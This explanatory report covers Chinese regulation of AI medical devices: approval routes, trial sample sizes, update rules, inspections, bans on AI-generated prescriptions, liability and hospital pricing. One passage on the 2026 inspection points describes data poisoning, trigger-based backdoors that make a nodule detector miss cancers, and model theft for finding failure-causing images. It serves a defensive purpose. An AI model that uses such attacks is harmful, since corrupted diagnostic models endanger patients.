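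In practice, developers of Class III products nearly always run trials. Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Approval of AI-Based Medical Devices in China From 2020 to 2025*, recorded the route for each of the 154 approvals they found:

| Route | Class III | Class II |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | 116 | 2 |
| Comparison with a similar product | 5 | 8 |
| Exemption | 2 | 21 |
| Total | 123 | 31 |

Most of the exempt products were image-processing software. Zhang and Yan worry that exemptions and comparisons may leave too little evidence about lower-risk products, and recommend clearer exemption criteria and stricter proof of equivalence.

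### How a trial of imaging software works

A trial of imaging software can be very different from a drug trial, because the doctors in it often read stored scans and the people scanned may never meet the researchers. Under the 2019 review points, the trial should preferably compare the software with a similar product or with the clinical reference standard, which is the best available way to establish the diagnosis. If neither is available, the trial can compare doctors who use the software with doctors who work without it.

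Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote an expert consensus on the statistics of these trials for a committee of China's device industry association. In one design they describe, several doctors read the same scans with and without the software, which shows whether it helps doctors in general or only a few individuals. This design normally needs at least five doctors, and at least four weeks should pass between the two readings so that they forget the scans.

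In a breast-ultrasound trial that Guo and colleagues use as an example, the researchers divided both the images and the readers into two groups. One group of readers first read half the images unaided and the other half with AI, while the other group did the opposite. After five weeks, everyone switched. The order of reading therefore could not favour either method.

Doctors who know they are using AI may also concentrate harder because they feel they are competing with the software, or relax and depend on it. The developers of EndoScreener, a program that finds growths during a colonoscopy, dealt with this by giving the control group a sham AI system, so the doctors believed they had AI help in every procedure.

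For the riskiest software, such as a program that helps identify critical illness, the 2019 review points call in principle for a clinical trial. A separate study of old records can serve as a pilot or cover rare types of case that would take too long to recruit. For less risky software, such a study may replace the trial. A trial should include as many hospitals as possible across a wide area, and those hospitals should not be the main sources of the training data. It must also follow the rules on good clinical practice that the NMPA and NHC issued jointly in 2022.

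### An illustrative calculation of trial size

Suppose a developer wants to show that its nodule detector has a sensitivity above 85%, meaning it finds more than 85% of positive cases. Based on earlier tests, the developer expects 90%. These figures are illustrative, not NMPA standards.

The official 2018 guideline on trial design gives the usual settings. The two-sided error rate is 5%, which limits the chance of approving a product that only seems to beat the target. The power is at least 80%, so a product that is as good as the developer expects has at least an 80% chance of passing. These settings correspond to values of 1.96 and 0.842 on the standard normal distribution. With P₀ as the target and P₁ as the expected sensitivity, the standard formula for a single-group test is:

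n = [1.96 × √(P₀(1 − P₀)) + 0.842 × √(P₁(1 − P₁))]² ÷ (P₁ − P₀)²

For this detector, it gives:

n = (1.96 × 0.3571 + 0.842 × 0.3)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 362.9

The developer needs 363 positive cases. The program would have to find about 322 of them, or 89%, because a result just above 85% could easily be luck.

The number of positive cases a developer needs depends heavily on the sensitivity it expects. A developer that expects 92% needs 176, while one that expects 88% needs 1,053. If a developer plans for 90% and recruits 363 cases, but the true sensitivity is 88%, it has a nearly two-in-three chance of failing even though the program exceeds the target.

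The 363 includes only positive cases. Guo and colleagues explain that a trial that recruits people as they arrive must divide this number by the share who have the condition. If one person in ten has a nodule, the trial needs 3,630 people. The developer also has to calculate the number of negative cases separately, from the program's specificity, the share of healthy cases it correctly leaves unmarked. The developer should also allow for unusable cases. If it expects to lose 20%, the highest rate the guideline normally assumes, it needs 454 positive cases to end up with 363.

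The 2018 guideline has another formula for diagnostic tests, which gives a much smaller sample size. The developer needs only 139 positive cases to estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points either way. This formula only sets how precise the estimate will be, so it doesn't give the developer an 80% chance of beating a target.

A single-group test is also a fairly weak design. It can show that a product meets a minimum standard but not that doctors do better with it. The guideline allows it when the technology is fairly mature and doctors understand the disease well, or when a control group is not feasible. The target must have support in the field. An official guideline for hip implants, for example, sets a target of good or excellent results in at least 85% of patients after a year. Guo and colleagues think the design can be used for software that sorts or refers patients,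 but urge great caution.

### Inspection, timing and special review

Before the approval decision, inspectors may visit the company. The NMPA's 2022 guide to these inspections covers both Class II and Class III devices. Inspectors check whether design and production records are genuine, complete and consistent with the application. They also look at any outside firm that did part of the development, which for an AI product could include a data-labelling company.

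Officials can also inspect the trial itself, which lets them check the evidence as well as the paperwork. Under a 2025 NMPA notice on trial inspections, the agency refuses registration if inspectors find that trial data are not authentic. The notice does not show how often inspectors find a problem.

Han and colleagues report that registration usually takes about 18 months without a trial and about 36 months or more with one. They describe a faster procedure, open to some products, that takes about 50 working days and has no registration fee. The 50 days can hardly include a trial, so the faster procedure probably saves less time than these figures suggest.

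The main fast procedure for AI products is special review for innovative devices. Of the 123 approvals of high-risk (Class III) AI products in Zhang and Yan's study, 19 came through this review, 2 through priority review and 2 through emergency approval. The other 100 followed the standard procedure.

In July 2026, 经济参考报's *多款产品获市场准入 AI医疗器械商业化提速* reported that a chest-CT program from United Imaging's AI company had entered innovation review. The program looks for several diseases and, according to the newspaper, was the first product based on a medical large model to enter this procedure in China. The CMDE must still judge the evidence before the program can be approved. The 2019 review points required developers to collect data, design and test separately for each function of their software. If the CMDE still applies this principle, a program that looks for ten diseases could need close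 to ten sets of evidence.

### What the NMPA and provincial regulators have approved

Zhang and Yan searched Drugdataexpy, a Chinese database, for devices whose official descriptions mentioned AI, algorithms or related terms. They chose it because the NMPA's website has no keyword filter that could pick out AI devices. They extracted the details independently and settled disagreements by discussion. The study includes standalone software and devices in which AI is a core component. It leaves out routine renewals but counts approvals of major changes, so the 154 approvals may cover fewer than 154 products.

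| Year | Approvals |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 9 |
| 2021 | 16 |
| 2022 | 26 |
| 2023 | 38 |
| 2024 | 45 |
| 2025, to 30 June | 20 |

Approvals grew by about 50% a year between 2020 and 2024. Growth appears to have slowed in the first half of 2025, though six months is too short to be sure.

All 154 approvals were for products intended for health professionals, not for direct use by patients. Radiology accounted for 106 approvals, and 96 were for products that use CT scans. Lung-nodule detectors alone received 14. Four companies held 38% of all approvals. CMDE reviewers have had plenty of practice, but mostly with similar products, many of them from the same few companies. This experience may be less useful for reviewing a program that works with text or covers many diseases.

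The study also found that 31 of the 154 approvals, or 20%, were in Class II. Wang (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in Chinese healthcare*, makes the common mistake of writing that the NMPA puts all AI medical software in Class III. All approvals in 2020 and 2021 were in Class III, but the Class II share then rose every year, from 3 of 26 in 2022 to 7 of 20 in the first half of 2025. Zhang and Yan attribute the change to the 2021 classification guideline.

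The mistake probably persists because provincial regulators approve domestic Class II devices, so a researcher who looks only at national approvals will find only Class III devices. In an earlier study focused on national approvals, Liu, Yu and a colleague found 59 AI devices by mid-2023, all Class III. Zhang and Yan's study leaves out devices whose official descriptions don't mention AI, so the true number of Class II products may be even higher.

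Other totals differ because they cover different things. The NMPA's own count, which 经济参考报 reported, was more than 110 by October 2025, but it covered only standalone Class III software based on deep learning. Zhang and Yan's total of 123 Class III approvals four months earlier also included AI inside larger devices, a few products with older or undisclosed methods, and major changes to existing products.

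Zhang, Li and colleagues counted 126 Class III products by December 2024, but Zhang and Yan's figures imply only 110 Class III approvals by the same date. The two teams probably searched in different ways or defined AI differently. Until the NMPA publishes a full list of AI devices in both classes, any exact total will depend on such choices.

### The first national standard

In October 2026, the 中财网 financial news item *AI医疗迈入合规量产时代 监管落地加速智能体规模化* reported the publication of GB/T 47941.1-2026, China's first national standard for AI medical devices. The standard's title translates as "Artificial intelligence medical devices: quality requirements and evaluation". The prefix GB/T means that the standard is recommended, not mandatory.

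The new national standard's title matches that of YY/T 1833, a series of industry standards that the NMPA published in 2022. Part 1 defines 158 terms, according to *行业标准《人工智能医疗器械 质量要求和评价 第1部分*. Part 2 covers datasets, and Part 3 covers labelling. The ".1" in the national standard's number suggests that it is also the first part of a series. If the national series follows the same order, this part covers vocabulary, and the requirements for datasets and labelling will come later.

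More national standards are likely. SESEC's *China To Establish National Intelligent Medical Device Standardization Working Group* (2026) reported that the market regulator approved a national working group, led by the NMPA, on 6 May 2026. The group's remit covers AI devices, medical robots and brain-computer interfaces. Common definitions and test methods would make it easier for the CMDE to compare companies' results.

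### Comparison with the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved many more AI devices than China has. Zhang and Yan report 691 by October 2023, and Liu and Yu report 950 by about 2024, so the present figure is almost certainly higher. The FDA started earlier, and the two countries define AI devices differently.

The bigger difference is in the risk classes. According to Wang, 96% of American AI devices are in Class II, whereas about 80% of the Chinese approvals in Zhang and Yan's study were in Class III. Most American products reached the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows, often without a new clinical trial, that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A Chinese developer of similar software will usually have to run a trial, which adds cost and time but also gives the regulator direct evidence about the product.

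Chinese approval is not necessarily a better guide to how a product will perform, because a small reader study on stored scans counts as a trial, and a well-documented 510(k) application may contain stronger data. The American rules may be changing. 中财网 reported in the same October 2026 item that the FDA had introduced a framework for generative AI devices, with risk tiers and oversight throughout a product's life.

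## Updates, inspections and safety monitoring after approval

Developers usually want to change an AI device soon after approval, because hospitals buy new scanners, doctors report mistakes and engineers find better algorithms. But the CMDE bases its decision on tests of one version, so the regulator has to decide which later versions to review. It also needs a way to find out when a product already in hospitals goes wrong.

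### Which updates need a new approval

Under the 2019 review points, an update is major if it affects the software's safety or effectiveness, and the maker must then apply to change the product's registration. Under SAMR's registration provisions, the CMDE reviews these applications, as well as first registrations, for the devices in its remit. An update that affects neither safety nor effectiveness is minor, and the maker handles it within its own quality system without applying. Companies therefore classify their own updates, and the regulator may not learn of a wrong classification until an inspection.

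The review points also classify updates to deep-learning software by their cause. An algorithm-driven update changes the algorithm, its structure or workflow, the ready-made framework it uses, or its inputs and outputs, and is usually major. A data-driven update results only from adding training data. It is major if the software's measured performance shows a statistically significant difference from the performance the regulator approved at the last registration.

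Retraining can be either a data-driven or an algorithm-driven update, depending on the data used. If a company adds new scans to its old training set and retrains the same network, the update is data-driven. If it discards the old scans and trains from scratch on new ones, the update is algorithm-driven, even if the network's design stays the same. This is sensible because the evidence behind the approval is much less relevant to a program that shares no training data with the approved version.

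Comparing each update with the last registered version is also useful, because if companies could compare it with the previous update instead, a series of small changes could take a product far from its approved performance without any of them counting as major.

The significance test has a weakness, though, because its result depends on the number of test cases as well as the size of the change. Suppose the approved version of a nodule detector found 90% of positive cases and the retrained version finds 87%, each measured on a separate set of 500 positive cases. The standard test for two proportions divides the difference by its standard error:

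z = (0.90 − 0.87) ÷ √(2 × 0.885 × 0.115 ÷ 500) ≈ 1.49

This is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the update would count as minor even though the new version misses 15 more cases in every 500. With 5,000 positive cases in each set, the same drop gives a z of about 4.7, and the update would be major. A small test set therefore makes it easier to avoid an application. The company would still have to validate the update. Testing both versions on the same scans would reveal smaller changes, but the review points do not specify a statistical method.

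The exact test may differ under the 2022 registration guideline. Beijing's 2023 draft inspection guide, which cites that guideline, still distinguishes algorithm-driven updates from data-driven ones and major updates from minor ones.

### A nodule detector through two updates

A year after the NMPA approves version 1.0 of a lung-nodule detector, its maker might add 4,000 scans from three more hospitals to the training set and retrain the network. The maker has to repeat the performance tests and carry out a clinical evaluation, even for a minor update. If sensitivity rises from 90% to 90.5%, and that difference is not significant on the test set, the maker can release version 1.1 without an application.

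The maker then replaces the network with a newer design and adds an estimate of how likely each nodule is to be cancer. The new network alone would normally make this update major, and the cancer estimate changes what doctors use the product for. For a substantial change of use, the 2019 review points apply the same rule as for a first approval, so the riskiest software needs a clinical trial in principle. For other changes, a study of old records can be enough. Version 2.0 has to wait for the regulator's decision, so hospitals keep using version 1.1.

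| Change to the detector | Type of update | New approval? |
|---|---|---|
| More training scans, no significant change in performance | Data-driven | No |
| More training scans, significant change in performance | Data-driven | Yes |
| Retraining after discarding the old scans | Algorithm-driven | Usually |
| New network design | Algorithm-driven | Usually |
| New medical use | Change of use | Yes, possibly with a new trial |

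The company must set its version-numbering rules in advance, and the rules must list all the typical kinds of major update. An inspector can then compare the version in a hospital with the one on the certificate. Under the Beijing draft, companies should also consider a way to return to the previous version, especially for riskier software, so that a bad update does not interrupt a hospital's work.

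The draft also lets a company move scans from the test set to the training set, but not the other way, because an algorithm would have an unfair advantage on scans it had already learned from.

Updates will probably become harder to classify as products take on more tasks. 经济参考报 quotes the founder of Shukun on the industry's shift from single-purpose tools to models that perform many tasks and combine scans with records and genetic data. If ten functions depend on one network, retraining it to improve one could alter the other nine. The Beijing draft requires separate update controls for each algorithm and an evaluation of how the algorithms work together, so a small improvement could require a lot of testing.

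### Systems that keep learning

A locked algorithm gives the same answer to the same scan until its maker releases an update. An adaptive algorithm changes as doctors use it, so the same scan might get a different answer a month later. The NMPA had approved 12 standalone AI products in Class III by the time *Supervision System of AI-based Software as a Medical Device* (Zhang Jiannan, Li Yingying and colleagues, 2022) appeared, and all of them were locked.

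Chinese rules keep adaptive algorithms out of ordinary patient care without banning them. According to Zhang and colleagues' legal guide to healthcare AI, the registration guideline requires makers to switch off adaptive functions or use them only for research, unless the regulator has approved them separately. The Beijing draft also requires companies to confirm and record that self-learning is off when they install the software. A detector therefore does not learn from a hospital's patients by itself, but its maker can still collect new cases, retrain the algorithm and release the result as an ordinary update.

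Developers cannot significantly change approved software without another review, even to improve it. This protects patients from untested changes, but the software can become less accurate as scanners and patients change.

Other regulators have looked for a compromise. In a 2019 discussion paper, the American FDA proposed that makers describe in advance which parts of their software might change and how they would test each change. Japan's revised law of the same year allows a similar plan if performance only improves. Neither the 2019 review points nor the Beijing draft includes such an option. Zhang Jiannan and colleagues doubted that the American or Chinese framework could really deal with adaptive algorithms, because no one can clearly explain how a black-box algorithm has changed after updating itself.

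### Factory rules for software

The NMPA's manufacturing quality rules apply to software as well as physical devices. In 2019 the agency added an appendix on standalone software, which covers production, quality control and the analysis of adverse events, among other subjects.

The on-site inspection guide for standalone software shows how inspectors apply these rules. For example, they look at the company's organisation chart and compare letters of appointment with work records to check that people do the jobs they were appointed to. The same person may not head both production and quality. The quality department must be able to work independently and have the power to decide on product quality.

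Copying a program rarely introduces a fault, so most of the risk comes from its design and data. The Beijing draft adapts the factory rules accordingly. Its section on premises covers the lighting and temperature of the rooms where doctors label scans, and the one on equipment covers the servers and software used in training. People who test an algorithm must not have any other role in its development. A company that outsources the algorithm or takes it from an open-source project must still employ its own testers and deployment staff, and it remains responsible for the algorithm's quality.

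The draft also requires every scan to be traceable. An inspector should be able to use a scan's unique number to find out who removed the patient's identifying details, who cleaned, labelled and reviewed the scan, who settled any disagreement and who added it to the database. If a detector keeps missing one kind of nodule, these records could link the errors to a single badly trained labeller.

The city's drug regulator wrote the guide partly to help its own inspectors understand AI devices, according to the drafting note. Its project team visited companies and talked with experts. The guide's stated aim suggests that some inspectors needed help with the technology in 2023, but also that a local regulator was already working on the problem.

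Inspection quality also varies between provinces, since provincial bodies do much of the inspecting. The NMPA's inspection centre, CFDI (2025), sets requirements for these bodies' staffing and quality systems. Inspection departments should in principle be separate from review departments, so that officials do not check the results of their own decisions.

### The November 2026 inspection points

On 8 October 2026, CFDI published draft national inspection points for AI devices and asked for comments by 28 October, according to 中国食品药品网, a news site on food and drug regulation. CFDI published the final version on 10 November. It covers both standalone AI software and AI components inside larger devices, according to a summary by 医疗器械创新网, a device-industry site. The document is guidance, but inspectors can use it to apply quality rules that bind companies.

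The inspection points cover an algorithm's development from requirements analysis through data collection, preparation and labelling to training. For each stage, they describe the main risks and the controls a company should have. A company's quality system must also cover any development, production or testing it outsources.

They emphasise four security threats. One is data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data, for example by labelling cancers as harmless, so that the algorithm learns to make errors. The 2019 review points already required companies to train algorithms on a closed network and to protect data when outside labellers work online.

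A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal. A nodule detector might work normally on ordinary scans but miss every nodule when a small mark appears in one corner. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find this because the test scans don't contain the mark, so inspectors need to know where the model and its components came from. The Beijing draft requires companies to record the source, download address, version and licence of open-source components.

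Model theft can mean copying the model's files or querying the model enough times to build an imitation. This harms the company first, but it can also endanger patients, because someone with a copy can take their time searching for images that cause the original to make errors. The fourth threat is information leaks, and the Beijing draft requires companies to control and record access to their databases.

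The 2019 review points gave only two examples of common attacks on this kind of software: exploiting flaws in a ready-made framework and contaminating the input data. The new list shows that the regulator has kept up with research on AI security. But finding a backdoor is much harder than listing it as a risk, and the public summary does not explain whether inspectors will run technical tests or mainly read the company's records.

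### What outsiders can learn about enforcement

CFDI publishes inspection findings that name the company and describe each fault. A list from CFDI (2026) records nine general faults at a maker of wound dressings in Changsha. The company's management representative had no experience in quality work and failed a test on the regulations during the visit. An ultraviolet light meter could measure up to 200 units, but its calibration certificate gave values of 354 and above. An earlier list from CFDI (2025) records seven faults at a maker of test kits, including incomplete design and development plans. Both companies had corrected the faults by the time CFDI published the lists.

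These findings show that inspectors look closely at physical products and their paperwork, but how they handle AI software is harder to judge. Recalls and penalties may be scattered across national and provincial notices, so the lack of a well-known case doesn't mean there are none. The November inspection points are also too new to have produced much of a record.

The NMPA also supervises devices through sampling. Under its 2026 plan, laboratories test devices against mandatory standards and the technical requirements in each product's registration. If a manufacturer fails to supply what a laboratory needs, or its technical requirements are too incomplete to test against, the laboratory alerts the provincial regulator, which must investigate. It is unclear whether the devices listed for sampling in 2026 include AI software. A useful test of a nodule detector would need a large set of scans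 that its developer had never seen.

Makers must also monitor adverse events, re-evaluate products on the market and recall them when necessary, according to Zhang and colleagues. But these duties depend on someone noticing that the software was at fault. If the software and the doctor both miss a nodule, the hospital will probably record a doctor's mistake, or record nothing until the patient returns with cancer. Products are also spreading to county hospitals and check-up centres. 经济参考报 describes these places as short of skilled staff, so they may benefit most from the software but also be least able to notice its errors.

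Zhang Jiannan and colleagues cite a study of 136 medical device recalls that followed serious adverse events, in countries including China and the United States, between October 2018 and May 2019. Software defects caused about 17% of them. The study covered all kinds of device, so this is not an estimate for AI.

Without a count of reports and recalls for AI devices, outsiders can't tell whether approved products perform as well in hospitals as they did in trials, or how often companies wrongly classify major updates as minor. Even with a count, a low number of reports could result from good software or from weak reporting. It would help to know how many hospitals use each product, how many scans it reads and how often doctors later find that it was wrong.

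### The early criticism and the response

In work funded by the Chinese Academy of Engineering, Zhang Jiannan and colleagues argued in 2022 that supervision after approval was much weaker than the review before it. China had no mature way of tracing algorithms or monitoring them in real time. Most standards were still in development, and there were too few large, reliable datasets for testing updated products. Data on how well the software worked in hospitals were scarce and hard to collect.

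The paper recommended a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products under supervision, and an early-warning system for high-risk software. It also called for more standards, shared test datasets and tools for tracking how adaptive algorithms perform.

The State Council's 2021 revision of the device regulations had already required makers to plan post-approval research and risk control, and had introduced a unique code for tracing each product. A national testing institute had also begun a project in 2020 to build a platform for checking medical AI throughout its life, including after updates.

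Regulators have made most progress since then on standards and inspection. The Beijing draft cites a 2023 industry standard on traceability and a draft standard on pre-trained models, which would help with products that adapt another developer's network. The new national working group on smart-device standards fills a gap in the organisations that write standards, according to GMT8 Press's *The General Administration of Market Supervision has approved the establishment* (2026). The November inspection points then gave inspectors nationwide a common text on AI.

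There is less evidence of progress on the other complaints. Standards and inspections can show whether a company follows good procedures, but they do not measure how often its product is wrong in a particular hospital. Regulators would need regular data from hospitals to measure this, including patients' later diagnoses to compare with the product's results.

### AI in the regulator's own work

The NMPA plans to use AI to improve its own supervision of drugs, medical devices and cosmetics. In its opinions on "Artificial Intelligence + Drug Regulation", dated 11 March 2026, it sets a goal of using AI effectively in reviews, inspections, testing and public services by 2030 (NMPA, 2026).

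In reviews, AI systems would help to classify products, assign tasks, check documents, identify problems and draft reports. Provincial regulators would test this in work such as reviewing Class II devices. Staff must check the results, and the system must record the whole process. For inspections, AI would help officials choose which companies to visit and find signs of violations. It would also analyse complaints and adverse-event reports, which could make it easier to notice when several hospitals report the same fault.

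The plan is useful evidence about the regulator's capacity because it acknowledges some of the regulator's weaknesses, which are mainly problems of coordination. It lists "inadequate collaboration mechanisms, inefficient business flows, lack of information sharing" among the problems to solve, and warns local agencies against building overlapping systems or putting AI into use without approval.

The evidence about staff is weaker. The plan calls for more training in digital skills but gives no number of reviewers or inspectors and no estimate of how many understand machine learning. The NMPA may want AI because it has too few experts for its growing workload. It may also be following the State Council, since the plan is meant to implement the State Council's wider "AI Plus" initiative.

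The plan prioritizes closer supervision of high-risk products, which it lists as vaccines, blood products, special drugs and injections of traditional Chinese medicine. AI devices are not on the list. Better software for handling adverse-event reports would still help with monitoring them, but only if hospitals submit the reports.

Yicai reported that at a meeting on the plan on 19 October 2026, the NMPA again called for more precise inspections and the training of specialists. The agency also promised support for priority areas, earlier advice to companies and a tolerant but prudent environment for innovation. It is thus trying to help the industry grow while improving its own ability to supervise it. Faster reviews could bring more products into hospitals before the regulator has good data on how existing ones perform.

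## What doctors and hospitals may use AI for, and who pays

Even after the device regulator approves a program, the NHC's rules of practice and the insurance authorities' price lists affect how hospitals use it.

### The 2022 rules on online care

The NHC's clearest limits on AI concern online consultations. China had more than 1,700 internet hospitals by the end of 2021, according to a June 2022 newspaper report. Customers sometimes chose a drug first, and a doctor or even AI software then produced a prescription to match.

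On 8 February 2022, the NHC and the National Administration of Traditional Chinese Medicine issued detailed rules on internet diagnosis and treatment. Article 13 requires doctors to verify their identity before a consultation and bars other people and AI software from impersonating them or providing care in their place. Article 21 requires the doctor who sees the patient to write the prescription and bans using AI to generate prescriptions automatically ("严禁使用人工智能等自动生成处方"). It also bans giving patients drugs before there is a prescription.

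These bans cover online care by medical institutions, not doctors' use of AI in a consulting room. However, Zhang and colleagues cite the bans when discussing treatment-planning software in general, and write that licensed professionals must check its recommendations.

The rules don't define "automatically generate". A program that sends a pharmacy a prescription no doctor has seen clearly breaks Article 21, while one that warns a doctor about a drug interaction does not. A program that drafts the whole prescription for a doctor to approve with one click is harder to classify, because the doctor formally issues the prescription but the software chooses the drug.

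Other articles limit what AI can do online. Patients must provide records of an existing diagnosis, and the doctor must end the consultation if it turns out to be a first visit or the patient's condition has changed. A chatbot therefore can't diagnose a new illness and pass the patient to an online doctor for treatment.

Hospitals must give the provincial health authority's monitoring platform access to their data. They keep medical records for at least 15 years, and chats, audio and video for at least three. An inspector can use these records to check whether a conversation took place, but the records may not show whether the doctor or a program wrote the replies. The rules set no penalties of their own and refer to existing laws, such as the Law on Doctors.

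### How provinces apply the bans

Several local governments have repeated the ban on automatic prescriptions. Beijing's health commission included it in a 41-article draft in August 2023 (Liang, 2023, *Beijing to ban AI-generated online medical prescriptions*). Asia Insurance Review later described the ban as part of the city's trial measures.

The national rules refer to care in general, but Fujian's measures of February 2024 specify that AI may not replace the doctor in diagnosis, prescribing or follow-up. Officials use data from the provincial platform to check that doctors were online and saw their patients. They also look for prescriptions that doctors wrote to a customer's order, wrote to match a purchase, or made larger than the treatment required.

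Hospitals in Fujian may use software to review prescriptions, but they need enough pharmacists to recheck the results. If a hospital doesn't correct a safety problem in time, officials can order it to stop using the technology. These measures were valid for two years, so they would have expired in February 2026 unless the province renewed them.

Fujian's checks are practical because officials can compare a prescription with a consultation record without knowing how an AI model works. The checks are well suited to catching sham consultations, but a doctor who holds genuine consultations and approves AI drafts without thinking would probably pass.

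In February 2025 Hunan's healthcare security bureau, which runs the province's public insurance, repeated the ban in a notice about prescriptions from online hospitals. The notice relied on the 2022 national rules, although Radio Free Asia's *Officials in China’s Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions* (2025) presented the ban as new. The notice also required online providers to connect to the province's insurance prescription centre, which could make the ban easier to enforce because the prescriptions pass through a system that the insurance authorities control.

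### The 2024 list of uses

The NHC also promotes AI. In November 2024 it published a reference list of more than 75 AI use cases, ranging from reading scans to managing hospital parking. Each entry explains the basic idea and how a hospital, clinic or company might use it.

In most of the clinical entries, the software assists a professional. It suggests diagnoses, tests, drugs and referrals to general practitioners and helps them write the record. It also checks prescriptions for pharmacists and warns of problems before the patient pays. The NHC thus encourages software that recommends a drug, but its online rules require the doctor to write the prescription.

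In a few entries, staff do much less. One describes software that phones patients after treatment, asks about their recovery and answers common questions. Another describes software that offers psychological counselling at any hour and can direct users to an emergency hotline. A third describes an acupuncture and massage robot that would have "自主评估与诊断" ("autonomous assessment and diagnosis").

The automatic phone calls are hard to reconcile with Fujian's rule on follow-up. They are probably acceptable if the software only collects information for a doctor to assess. But a patient may ask whether a new pain is serious, and answering would mean giving medical advice.

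The list is only a reference, so hospitals don't have to adopt any of these uses. The entries describe the expected benefits at length, such as shorter waits and less work for doctors, but they set no minimum accuracy.

### Promotion and restriction in the 2025 opinions

The NHC and four other agencies turned this encouragement into targets in their opinions on "AI + healthcare" (document No. 30, 20 October 2025). By 2027 medical institutions should widely use AI to support primary care, specialist decisions and services for patients. By 2030 AI should support nearly all primary care, and hospitals at the secondary level and above (all but the smallest) should generally use it for reading scans and supporting clinical decisions.

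The opinions list 24 applications. They encourage larger hospitals to move from imaging software that detects one disease to software that covers several diseases of the same organ. They also call for intelligent rehabilitation services in every specialist rehabilitation hospital and in the rehabilitation departments of top-level general hospitals.

The fourth part of the document deals with safety. It calls for different levels of control depending on a product's users, purpose and risk, and for supervision from development through to use. The same subjects often appear on both sides:

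| Subject | What the opinions promote | What they restrict or supervise |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care | Nearly complete coverage by 2030 | AI has a supporting role |
| Medical large models | New models for particular diseases and specialties | Filing, testing and continuous monitoring |
| Patient data | Shared datasets and "trusted data spaces" | Authorisation to use clinical data, and lists of prohibited practices |
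| Hospital purchasing | Early use of Chinese-made smart equipment | Warnings against disorderly competition and waste |

The government promotes clinical AI in more specific terms than it restricts it. Most of the safeguards have no deadline. The main exception is a system of standards, due to be largely complete by 2030. Nearly all clinics are supposed to have AI that same year, so many will have to choose and install software before the standards are ready.

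The opinions also assign most of the safeguards to government. Hospitals and research institutions must strengthen data security, but the opinions don't require a hospital to test a program on its own patients or report the program's errors. They also don't repeat the ban on automatic prescriptions, which still applies under the 2022 rules. They do call for ethics rules, and a guideline of August 2026 provides some for research on medical imaging.

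A separate trial document on clinical decision-support systems gives hospitals more specific duties. Zhang and colleagues say it covers ethics review, clinical management, safety and how the software fits into the hospital's other systems. Officials also expect hospitals to monitor how well the software diagnoses.

By August 2026, primary care institutions had introduced 19 kinds of AI application, according to 央视新闻's *国家卫生健康委：基层医疗卫生机构已开展19项智能应用* (2026). Decision support for general practitioners had reached 900 counties and districts in 28 provinces, plus 21 districts in the four largest municipalities, or about a third of China's county-level areas. The figures don't show how many clinics in each area have the software or how often doctors use it.

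The NHC is still adding settings where it wants AI used. GMT8 Press' *National Health Commission* (2026) reports that in a June notice the NHC asked urban community health centres to explore assisted diagnosis, prescription checks and automatic note-taking.

### Who answers for a wrong result

Under China's Civil Code, a hospital must compensate a patient harmed by a doctor's negligence. The patient normally has to show that the hospital or its staff were at fault, so the doctor's conduct is still central. Chen and Wang emphasise the responsibility of the signing doctor, which is not reduced when the software performs well.

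Under the 2022 rules for online care, an internet hospital with its own licence bears responsibility itself. If it is only a second name for a physical hospital, the physical hospital is responsible. Companies that help run an internet hospital are responsible according to their contracts with it.

A developer may be liable if its product is defective. Under the Civil Code, a patient harmed by a defective medical device can claim compensation from either the manufacturer or the hospital, and a hospital that pays can then recover the money from the manufacturer.

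However, it may be hard to prove that software is defective. A nodule detector with 90% sensitivity misses one positive case in ten even when it works as approved, so a single missed nodule proves very little. The patient would need evidence of a wider fault, such as an update that made the software worse. The developer could also point to the warning that doctors must not rely on the software's output alone.

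Liability is less clear for software that isn't legally a medical device, such as a program that processes only patients' complaints. The Civil Code's rule on defective devices might not apply to it, which would leave the hospital with more of the risk. Hospitals that build their own language models could face a similar problem, because they are both the developer and the user.

Zhang and colleagues describe responsibility as shared among developers, institutions and clinicians, but do not explain how a court would divide it. No Chinese court ruling on a clinical AI error has come to light. One may exist, since courts don't publish every judgment, but many medical disputes are settled without a ruling.

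Xinhua reported in July 2026 on industry calls for a clearer chain of responsibility, in which AI screens first and a doctor rechecks the result. This would make it easier to tell who should have caught a mistake. But doctors save less time if they must recheck every scan, and saving time is the main way a hospital can recover the cost of the software.

### What the price lists pay for

By November 2024, when the National Healthcare Security Administration was writing new price guidelines for radiology, ultrasound and rehabilitation, it had decided that patients should not be charged separately for AI. According to 杨 and 李 (2024), reporting for the state broadcaster CCTV, the agency reasoned that AI can make doctors more efficient but can't yet fully replace them, and that it would be unfair to charge patients for the software when they already pay for the diagnosis.

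China's pricing rules class AI assistance as an "extension item" (扩展项). Hospitals get a billing code for the AI-assisted service, but its price is the same as the ordinary service's, so they earn the same whether they use AI or train more staff.

The agency extended this approach to pathology, the examination of tissue and cells under a microscope, in guidance issued in December 2025, according to IANS's *Ethical issues on data compliance loom as China's healthcare leans on AI* (2026). Shanghai and Chongqing have since put the guidance into effect. The table gives the maximum prices for one pathology diagnosis, in yuan, from each city's price list.

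| City and hospital level | Ordinary diagnosis | With AI | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, all levels | 110 | 110 | 5 June 2026 |
| Chongqing, tertiary (largest) | 105 | 105 | 27 February 2026 |
| Chongqing, secondary | 85 | 85 | 27 February 2026 |
| Chongqing, primary | 75 | 75 | 27 February 2026 |

Chongqing forbids hospitals from billing for both kinds of diagnosis at once. Chongqing and Shanghai both include the cost of buying or developing software in the basic price, so a hospital can't pass it on as a separate charge. The insurance authorities pay more for some services. In Shanghai, for example, a hospital can charge up to twice the normal price for a diagnosis on frozen tissue during an operation.

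Chongqing also abolished 144 older billing items, according to the city's notice. One was a separate item for computer-assisted diagnosis of cervical cells, so the reform removed an existing way of charging for diagnostic software.

The effect on a hospital depends on how many patients it has. Suppose a system costs 3 million yuan and lasts five years. These figures are illustrative, though a hospital manager told Xinhua that developing a system can easily cost several million. A hospital that makes 100,000 pathology diagnoses a year would spend 6 yuan on the system for each one:

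3,000,000 ÷ (5 × 100,000) = 6

A hospital that makes 10,000 a year would spend 60 yuan on each, more than half of Shanghai's price. The larger hospital could recover its 6 yuan by saving a few minutes of a pathologist's time, but the smaller one would probably lose money. Running costs would raise both figures.

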